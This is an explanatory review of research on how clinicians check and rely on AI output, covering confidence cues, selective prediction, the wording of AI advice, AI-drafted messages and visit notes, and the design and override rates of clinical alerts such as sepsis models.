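The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them was also the model that had given the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

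Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, averaged over all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the three with errors was about 15 points. In Qazi's first trial, similar errors had lowered the six-case average by 14 points, so the cues may prevent about half of the harm. This estimate is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians.

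The two cues always appeared together, so the trial can't show designers which one worked. The statement of ChatGPT's general accuracy could help only by making physicians more sceptical of every recommendation, which is useful when half of the recommendations contain errors but can do harm when the AI is accurate. The light could direct their scepticism to the cases that warrant it.

The light might also work less well on an LLM's natural errors. When asked to rate the text, a model may well detect an error that a researcher inserted, because the model did not make it. It is more likely to miss an error that it made unprompted. Other models may also share the error, since developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose three models each miss 20% of errors. When all three miss the same error, the physician sees a reassuring colour beside wrong advice. This happens with less than 1%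 of errors if the models miss them independently, but with 20% if they all miss the same ones.

### Withholding the doubtful answers

Selective prediction uses the confidence score to decide whether to show the clinician an answer. In the earlier example, the system would withhold the 25 least certain answers, which contain 12 of the 20 errors. Of the 75 answers it shows, 67 are right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 89%. The clinician still makes all 100 decisions, unlike with a system that decides some cases alone.

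*Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on confidence scores for answers to medical image questions, argues for staying silent when unsure. Clinicians have to verify every suggestion, and a confident wrong one can bias them or take extra work to rule out. A system that made fewer suggestions but was usually right could therefore save time as well as prevent errors.

A drawback of this design is that 13 of the 25 withheld answers are right. If the clinician accepts every answer on screen, a system that shows all of its answers leads to 80 right decisions. Withholding the 25 improves on that only if the clinician gets more than 13 of those cases right without the system's help.

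| Clinician's accuracy on the 25 withheld cases | Right decisions out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 82 |
| 52% | 80 |
| 44% | 78 |

Selective prediction therefore depends on how well clinicians handle the cases the AI is unsure about. Their usual accuracy without AI may not predict their accuracy on these cases, because they know that an AI has looked at the case and given no answer.

### What clinicians did when the model deferred

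In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested whether that knowledge changes decisions. They gave 259 clinicians the same task as in their heatmap experiment, rating how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure. The clinicians then decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three diseases.

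Each clinician worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each disease from "unlikely" to "likely". One group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead, with the patient's other scores still visible. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system wouldn't have these diagnoses and would withhold far more good advice.

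The table covers only the decisions on which the AI's prediction was likely to mislead.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed ones. The wrong predictions had lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them restored only five. The remaining seven-point gap from the no-AI cases could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients because delaying their antibiotics can be dangerous.

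One explanation is that clinicians read "the model defers to you" as "no disease". Many medical alerts appear only when the software finds a problem, so users have good reason to take silence as reassurance. A clinician who sees "likely" beside heart failure and no score beside pneumonia may conclude that the AI looked for pneumonia and didn't find it. Jabbour and colleagues had tried to prevent this by requiring clinicians in this group, before continuing, to choose the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Clinicians also had to rate the disease whose score was withheld, like the other two, so they couldn't skip it.

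Jabbour and colleagues also suggest availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. The heart failure score brings that disease to mind, and the clinician gives less thought to pneumonia.

Neither explanation fits all of the results. If the message made clinicians think a disease was absent or unlikely, they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI. They gave them about as often (41% and 40%), though both figures are so imprecise that a moderate drop is possible. Fatigue may also account for some of the missed treatments in both AI groups, because clinicians always did the cases without AI first and no group did all nine cases without it.

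The comparison between the two AI groups avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. It suggests that withholding wrong predictions reduces unneeded treatments (41% against 55%) but not missed treatments (42% against 41%).

Missed treatments rose 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, and two points among the 78 who had. Experience with such tools may teach people what a missing prediction means. But the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the subgroups reliably.

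Withholding all of the AI's output may be safer than withholding part of it. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bondi and colleagues on a wildlife conservation task, in which people saw either the AI's whole output or none of it. In that experiment, withholding the output did reduce the harm from a wrong AI. If a system withheld its scores for all three diseases, no visible score could draw clinicians away from the disease it was unsure about, but it would also hide correct predictions about the other two.

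### Why simulations make silence look safer

In most evaluations of selective prediction, clinicians never see the system withhold a prediction. Researchers collect clinicians' answers with and without AI, then use the answer given without AI for each case where the system would stay silent. This assumes that the system's silence doesn't affect the clinician's answer, but Jabbour's results suggest it may.

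In an influential 2023 study, Wang and colleagues showed clinicians an AI's confidence in its answers, with a matching colour, and warned them not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low. Forty clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without the AI. It raised their accuracy from 87% to 96%, but in 132 of 8,000 readings it led a clinician who had been right without it to a wrong answer. When the AI's confidence was only 25%, the clinicians did worse with it than without it, despite the warning. All the clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

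Wang and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the AI had given no diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead. The number of misled readings fell from 132 to 77, a drop of 42%. But the clinicians also lost some good advice, so total errors fell only from 290 to 265. Those 16 scans account for 640 readings, so if knowing that the AI had withheld its diagnosis lowered clinicians' accuracy on them by four percentage points, it would add about 26 errors and cancel the benefit. In Jabbour's study, clinicians were seven percentage points less accurate when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked without AI, although that gap could be due to chance.

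In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) used a second model, the "auditor", to identify doubtful predictions in records from two hospitals' emergency departments. They simulated clinicians' responses with fixed rules. For example, the simulated clinicians accepted the AI's prediction only if it was worse than their own assessment, and always did so for elderly patients.

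For discharge decisions at one of the hospitals, the clinicians were better than the AI at predicting which patients would return within 30 days. They scored 0.905 and the AI scored 0.814, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulated clinicians dropped to 0.814 when they saw every prediction and rose to 0.914 with the best version of suppression. For triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians, suppression did slightly worse than showing every prediction (0.784 against 0.796). This fits the earlier calculation that withholding an answer helps only if the clinician is more likely than the AI to be right about it.

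Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how users would interpret a missing prediction. Users might start to ignore a tool that responds only some of the time. Or they might learn that it stays silent when it is likely to be wrong, and assume that any answer it shows is right. In the worked example, eight of the 75 visible answers are wrong, and clinicians who stopped checking would miss all eight.

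### Who accepts more advice from a selective system?

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that an AI's silence changes how people treat later advice. In an online experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group got AI advice on every decision, and the other got it on only some. The researchers chose at random when the AI would stay silent and kept the quality of its advice the same in both groups, so any difference between them came from the silence and how the system presented it.

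People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, while others tended to accept less. The results suggest that self-rated experts find it tiring to compare advice with their own opinions, and that an occasional silence spares them some of this work. Less confident people may instead feel left alone with a decision they wanted help with.

The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If senior doctors became more receptive in the same way, they would accept more of a medical AI's good advice, but perhaps also more of the errors that its filter let through. Testing this would require real clinicians and some wrong advice.

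A designer could also combine selective prediction with a clinician-first workflow. The clinician would rate all three diseases before learning which ones the AI had scored, so a message that the AI had deferred on pneumonia, for example, could not influence the clinician's first rating of it. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw the message before they gave any rating, so the study did not test whether rating first would prevent the missed treatments.

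## How does the form of the output change the way it is checked?

A designer who decides to show the AI's output must also choose its form. Suppose a blood test shows a dangerously high potassium level. The software could flag the result, recommend a repeat test today, or draft a message asking the patient to come in. A doctor who gets the flag has to work out what the result means and what to do. A doctor who gets the recommendation only has to agree with it, and one who gets the draft only has to press "send". The more finished forms save the doctor more work, but some of that work is the thinking that would have exposed a mistake.

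### Instructions and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues ran the main experiment on wording in 2021, testing 438 clinicians and 516 lay people online (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 2022). Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so one participant might read about a white man and another about a Black man in the same situation.

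About a fifth of participants had no AI. The others had advice from either an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, or a version the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model would have suggested medical help.

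| Clinicians' odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black men compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

*A value of 1 means equal odds.*

Clinicians showed no detectable bias without AI or with the flag, but the biased instruction raised their odds of calling the police by about half for both groups of men. The odds ratio for Black men with the flag, 1.12, is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.65), so the flag may have biased decisions about them as much as the instruction did.

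There is stronger evidence that wording changed how closely clinicians followed the model. When the biased model's output was an instruction to call the police, clinicians' odds of calling were 2.8 times as high (1.8 to 4.4). When the output was only a flag, the odds hardly changed (odds ratio 0.87, 0.57 to 1.33). If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30% of cases, an instruction would raise that to about 55%, while a flag would leave it near 30%.

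Flags also reduced the influence of the unbiased model, from an odds ratio of 2.7 to 1.6. So flags work partly by lowering reliance in general, which helps when the model is bad and hurts when it is good. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because participants in the instruction groups saw advice on every call, while those in the flag groups saw nothing on calls without a flag.

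The best wording for AI advice may depend on the clinician's experience. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Calisto and colleagues in which junior clinicians benefited from assertive advice and experts preferred suggestions. Junior clinicians are also the most likely to follow a wrong instruction, so assertive advice could help them on average but be riskier when the AI is wrong.

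*Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that descriptive systems, such as those that flag a risk, can favour certain goals and values even though they leave the clinician to judge what to do. In Adam's experiment, for example, someone had chosen to flag the risk of violence but not the risk that a police visit would harm the patient.

### Drafted replies to patients

A drafted reply contains both the finding and the recommendation, but often doesn't state them separately. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the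 errors in all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelt a drug's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians noticed. At least 13 physicians missed each error, including the misspelling, which should have been the easiest to see.

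Between 35% and 45% of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A hospital that counted edited drafts as properly checked would overestimate its safety.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. The simulation had no group that wrote replies unaided, so it can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. But the drafts didn't prompt most of them to look for it.

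In ordinary care, clinicians reject most drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 real drafts at Stanford and found that clinicians had used only 132. The used drafts had fewer errors (0.27 per draft, compared with 0.69), so clinicians were probably screening out many of the bad ones. The errors that were less common in used drafts were mostly conspicuous, such as an incomplete answer or the wrong patient's name. A few subtle errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in used drafts.

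This fits the idea that clinicians catch what looks wrong and miss what is absent, but the evidence is limited. The drafts that clinicians used contained only 36 errors. An LLM labelled the errors, and its labels exactly matched a physician's on only half of a 100-message sample. Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts rather than in the sent messages, so clinicians may have corrected some before sending.

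### Where the saved time comes from

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) measured how long doctors spend on drafts. Nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing the answer themselves, editing a draft from the LLM GPT-4o, or telling the LLM what to change.

| | Average time per answer | Drafts that doctors changed | Average time when they changed the draft |
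| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 52 seconds | | |
| Editing | 28 seconds | 24% | 50 seconds |
| Instructing the LLM | 46 seconds | 35% | 85 seconds |

Editing a draft took about as long as writing an answer from scratch. Nearly all of the time saved came from drafts that the doctors accepted as they were, which works out to about 21 seconds each. That is long enough to read 60 words once, with a few seconds left to think about them. If *e* is the share of drafts a doctor edits, the average time in seconds is roughly

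21 × (1 − *e*) + 50 × *e*

At *e* = 0.24 this gives 28 seconds, and at *e* = 1 it gives 50, so the saving almost disappears if every draft needs a change. Low-quality drafts in real use may already be near that point. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, 2026) reports a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient messages in which drafts often created more editing work than they saved. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found inconsistent time savings in live pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

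Some of the surgeons left in advice they disagreed with. One draft said that a patient could take a "head bath" a week after surgery. The surgeon would have said two weeks, but left the advice in because it was "not completely wrong". If he had written the answer himself, he would presumably have written two weeks. With a draft to check, he only had to decide whether its advice was bad enough to change, so advice he would not have given could stay in.

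Even so, other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been produced, rated the answers based on LLM drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those the surgeons wrote themselves. They judged 14 of the 144 answers written without a draft harmful, compared with seven edited drafts and five that the LLM had revised on instruction. The answers written without a draft were about a quarter as long, and some were so brief that they left out important conditions. So a good draft that is weakly checked can be safer than a hurried answer written without one, at least for common questions.

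### AI-written visit notes

Ambient scribes record a consultation, transcribe it and use an LLM to draft the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and signs. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to assess 356 of their own draft notes from a 2024 pilot. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and real information that the software had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the notes, they found an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the physician had not recommended.

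Physicians could only report the omissions they noticed, so the true rate was probably higher. Researchers who script the consultation know what the note should contain, and they find more omissions. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five products on 14 simulated visits. On average, the products left out or got wrong 26% of the key clinical details, and omissions made up 76% of the errors.

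Better models may reduce omissions more slowly than invented content. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 2 of 100 summaries contained invented content and 25 had omissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, but the difference between the two error rates is large.

Rereading a note won't reveal an omission, so the clinician has to rely on memory. Taylor's physicians typically assessed their notes about four hours after the visit, by which time they may have seen a dozen other patients. Clinicians leave things out of their own notes too. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), found that AI was less likely than clinicians to omit information but more likely to add irrelevant or invented details. However, omissions in a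 clinician's own note are at least sometimes deliberate, whereas a clinician reviewing an AI's note may not know that anything was left out.

Clinicians fill some of the gaps in notes drafted by AI scribes. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewing 248 notes added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. Some of the additions were probably things nobody had said aloud, such as examination findings, so they don't all represent mistakes by the software.

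It is less clear how carefully clinicians review these notes. Physicians in the Davis pilot left 15% of notes unedited, and individual physicians changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average. If they were equally likely to leave a note unedited whether or not it had a serious error, about 60 of the pilot's 7,545 notes would have had a serious error and no edits. The real number could be lower, because physicians are more likely to edit a note with an obvious mistake. But they could also have edited other notes and missed the serious error, as Biro's physicians did. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 41% of the 141 users said they corrected nearly all their AI-written notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of them or fewer.

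No one seems to have directly measured how many errors clinicians miss. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, note that studies of scribes in use have measured time and burnout, but not whether clinicians catch errors. They propose testing this in simulated visits with errors planted in the notes, much like Biro's test of drafted messages.

The time figures suggest that a thorough review could use up most of the time that the tool saves. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The emergency department study estimated the tool's time savings partly from reading speed, at about 45 seconds per note. Typing the final notes in full would have taken about 4.2 minutes each, though the notes in the simulations may have been longer.

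*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) reports that in the largest study of AI scribes in use, covering 8,581 clinicians, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled visits. A doctor who sees 20 patients in that time would save 48 seconds per patient. Residents, the doctors still in specialist training, saved 94 minutes of total time in the record system per eight hours, far more than the average. They may have saved more because they had more paperwork to begin with, but Raka and colleagues worry that residents are also the least prepared to find the scribes' errors.

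### Chat windows and structured panels

A chat window lets clinicians ask whatever they like but answers in a block of text, while a structured panel puts particular kinds of information in fixed places. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases while thinking aloud. With a chat window, the clinicians mostly used the LLM to look things up. They scanned its answer for one detail that confirmed what they already thought, then moved on.

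Five of the clinicians had more structured instructions. They first wrote a referral note, as if to a human specialist, and then gave it to the LLM. They engaged more deeply with its answers. Writing the note may have helped by making them organise the case themselves, much like answering before seeing the AI's advice. But the researchers also guided these clinicians more closely, which may explain part of the effect.

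The clinicians also reviewed 14 designs for visual panels. They found it easier to compare and criticise the AI's reasoning when they could see its parts side by side. They disliked probability statements and panels with several layers to click through, which is a problem for designers who want to show uncertainty or keep the supporting evidence one click away.

Zhu and colleagues tested a working panel with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The panel showed how a patient's risk had changed over time, which factors contributed most, how the patient compared with others, and a short recommendation from an LLM. Clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence with the panel than without it, but their diagnostic accuracy was about the same, so the added confidence is an improvement only if they were too unsure of themselves before.

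Senior clinicians explored the panel's data more actively and used it to challenge the AI's conclusion. Junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it to organise their analysis. A panel lets clinicians check the AI's conclusion, but junior clinicians, who most need to check it, may use the panel least.

Adding a written summary to charts can influence how clinicians explore the data. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) gave 16 health professionals charts of a simulated patient's activity, sleep and blood pressure, with and without LLM summaries, and then a chat window for further questions. The summaries saved time but also anchored the professionals' exploration of the charts. This does little harm if the summary is right, and the averages in these summaries were typically within 1% of the true values,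 but it would matter more if a summary left out a week of bad readings.

These three studies support panels as a way to make checking easier. They don't establish that clinicians catch more AI errors with a panel than with a chat window, because none was designed to make that comparison.

### Links to the source

Designers can also link each statement in a draft to the part of the record or transcript it came from. A doctor who doubts a sentence saying that a patient takes methadone could click on it and read what the patient said. These links help doctors catch invented content and statements attributed to the wrong person. In Kuhn's example, a clinician's question ends up in the note as a fact reported by the patient, an error that reads naturally and is hard to spot without the transcript.

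Little published evidence shows whether clinicians open such links. The clinicians in Rahdari's study skimmed the text and disliked nested interfaces, which suggests that clinicians would leave many links unopened. Checking links also takes time. If each link takes five seconds, a doctor who saves 48 seconds per patient can check about nine before the saving is gone.

Links could even do harm if clinicians don't open them. Rahdari and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians trusted an LLM's answers more when the answers included citations. A clinician who sees a link beside every sentence may assume the sentences are well supported and read them less critically.

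Links also can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. To show omissions, the software would have to highlight the parts of the conversation that the note doesn't use. This could produce a lot of highlighting, because most of a conversation is irrelevant to the note. Fixed headings are a simpler aid, because an empty space under "Allergies" is easier to notice than a missing sentence in a paragraph. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* recommends putting content into predictable sections, partly because important information is harder to find in long notes.

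A second AI could also look for errors. Chen and colleagues built a checker whose best version found 58% of the specific errors that a physician identified in drafted messages. The physician agreed with 44% of the errors it reported. Clinicians would have to dismiss more than half of its warnings, and might soon stop reading them.

Being able to see the source isn't always enough to catch an error. The physicians in Biro's study could compare each patient's message with the draft reply, but three-quarters of them still missed the child's ketoacidosis. They also needed a reason to read the message without relying on the draft.

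### Leaving part of the work unfinished

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) describes two ways that drafting can fail. Clinicians may have to edit a draft so heavily that it saves them no work, or they may send a poor draft unedited and put the patient at risk. Better drafts need less editing, but they may also make it harder to prevent clinicians from sending the remaining poor ones unedited, because a clinician who rarely finds an error has less reason to keep looking.

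One compromise is for the software to write the routine parts of a text and leave the important decisions blank. A draft about recovery from cataract surgery could explain why water is a risk to the eye, but leave the surgeon to fill in the number of weeks before a head bath. The surgeon who would have said two weeks would then have had to enter that number. This form of cognitive forcing requires only a few words, so it should take less time than writing the whole answer. It would not have helped with the child's ketoacidosis, though, because a designer can leave a blank only where the software detects that a decision is needed.

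## Why are some alerts acted on and others ignored?

Underreliance, or rejecting correct output, is a particular risk with alerts, because clinicians dismiss so many of them. Override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. In what is known as alert fatigue, clinicians who have seen enough false alarms override alerts out of habit, including the rare one that could have prevented harm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found that some nursing staff had dealt with alert fatigue by switching alarms off.

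The number of alerts probably matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in which British nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than those who got fewer than 10. But the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey at a single centre, alert fatigue was only modestly associated with nurses' intention to override, so other things must matter too.

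### How the threshold sets the workload

A predictive alert usually starts as a risk score, and someone has to choose the score at which the alert fires. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (share of cases flagged) | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity (share of others not flagged) | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 40 | 30 |
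| False alerts | 95 | About 29 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 51% |
| Patients with the condition but no alert | 10 | 20 |

The higher threshold cuts the number of alerts from 135 to 59, but ten more patients with the condition go unflagged. The lower threshold therefore flags roughly one more of these patients for every eight extra alerts.

Those ten patients benefit only if clinicians keep responding to alerts. If clinicians act on 80% of the true alerts at the higher threshold, they help 24 patients. If the extra false alarms at the lower threshold cause them to act on less than 60% of the true alerts, they help fewer than 24.

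According to *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, the workload also depends on how a clinic handles repeated alerts for the same patient and how often alerts concern a risk the clinician already knows about.

### What a high override rate means

At the lower threshold, a clinician who judged every alert perfectly would override 95 of the 135, or 70%. A clinician who dismissed 70% of the alerts at random would have the same override rate but would miss 28 of the 40 patients with the condition. A low override rate can also be a bad sign, because a clinician who overrode only 20% would accept 108 alerts, at least 68 of them false.

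Clinicians override many alerts for good reasons. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites earlier research in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of drug allergy alerts, often because the recorded reaction was not life-threatening or the drug was only a probable match. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists other reasons, including duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing. Some alerts also malfunction. In one example from *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, a reminder to check a hospital patient's home medications also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

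To judge oversight, a hospital needs to know how many of the *correct* alerts clinicians override, which means finding out what happened to the patients. Asking for a reason with each dismissal would help, but when 70% of alerts are false, most of that extra work falls on clinicians who are right to dismiss them. Some may accept a doubtful alert because they fear a recorded dismissal will count against them in court. Another proposal is for software to learn to suppress the alerts each prescriber ignores, but this could hide correct alerts ignored out of habit. The review that describes the British nurses found that researchers had tested such remedies only at single sites.

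### Two sepsis systems

The best-known example of an alert with a low predictive value is the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical records company Epic Systems released in 2018. University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and published their results in 2021. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that when the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of sepsis, so clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

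Clinicians already knew about many of those cases. The model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 183, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. A clinician who had learned to ignore the alerts would have been ignoring warnings that were rarely useful, though each of the 183 patients could have benefited from one.

This is partly because Epic defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict what clinicians had already recognised. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites a later study in which the model's accuracy was 87% with data from all stages of care but 53%, barely better than guessing, with only the data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

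The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) from Johns Hopkins University had much better results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* gives the figures for its alerts.

| | Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | TREWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 18% of hospital stays | About 7 per 100 encounters |
| Share of sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% | 38% of those that clinicians evaluated |
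| Clinicians' response | Not measured | Evaluated 89% of alerts, 73% within three hours |
| Patient outcomes | Not measured | Lower mortality when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours |

The table exaggerates the difference in accuracy because the studies defined and counted sepsis differently. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) cites a predictive value of only 16.7% for TREWS among patients not yet on antibiotics. The difference in response may be real. Mirugwe reports, second-hand, that staff at one health system acknowledged just 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

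The mortality result comes from a 2022 study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. But patients were not randomly assigned to these groups, which depended on how clinicians responded. A clinician may confirm an alert quickly because the patient has an obvious, treatable infection, and a team too busy to open the alert may be slow with everything else too. In Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, Roy Adams, one of the researchers, said that such workplace factors had little effect on how clinicians responded. Even so, TREWS was monitoring every patient, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without it.

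Mirugwe credits much of TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped design it, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in their training data, what they predicted and how hospitals supported them. At clinicians' request, the version of TREWS at one hospital waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it raised an alert. This gave up some warning time to make the alert more believable.

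Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems, setting the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital can't simply copy another hospital's setting.

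High specificity doesn't guarantee a high predictive value either. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new version raised false alarms for only 4% of patients without sepsis, against 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. But sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% against 6.4%), and the alert's predictive value was lower there (20% against 26%).

These figures count each hospital visit once, at the first alert. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeats for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but not the proportion that are false. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

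A model with poor accuracy can still speed up treatment. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a 2019 randomised trial of 598 emergency patients. Patients got antibiotics sooner when staff could see the Epic alerts than when the researchers silenced them. Pharmacists also received the alerts, which may have helped.

### Interrupting the clinician

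*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether an alert should interrupt clinicians. In neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model estimated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the risk was 2% or more, the clinician got either a pop-up that interrupted them or just a line in the patient summary reading "elevated suicide risk score". The threshold limited alerts to 8% of visits.

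| | Pop-up | Line in the summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen the patient | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented a risk assessment | 22% | 4% |

The pop-up clearly worked better, but the first row overstates its effect on care. Clinicians responded to the pop-up by choosing to screen 121 times, but in 58 of those cases they documented no assessment. Some may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked just to close the window. The quiet line seems not to have helped, since clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of similar visits a year earlier.

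The model probably overestimated the risk of suicide attempts in these clinics, so the other 58% of pop-ups shouldn't be counted as missed opportunities. Its average estimate of about 3.4% implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days, but Walsh and colleagues found none in the records. Some of the difference may be because patients went to other hospitals or because the screening helped them.

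### The recipient, the moment and the action

Columbia University's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* is the registration of a trial that compared sending alerts to different clinicians. It randomised 25,668 patients to a nurse alert, a prescriber alert, both or neither. The trial is complete, but its results don't seem to be public yet.

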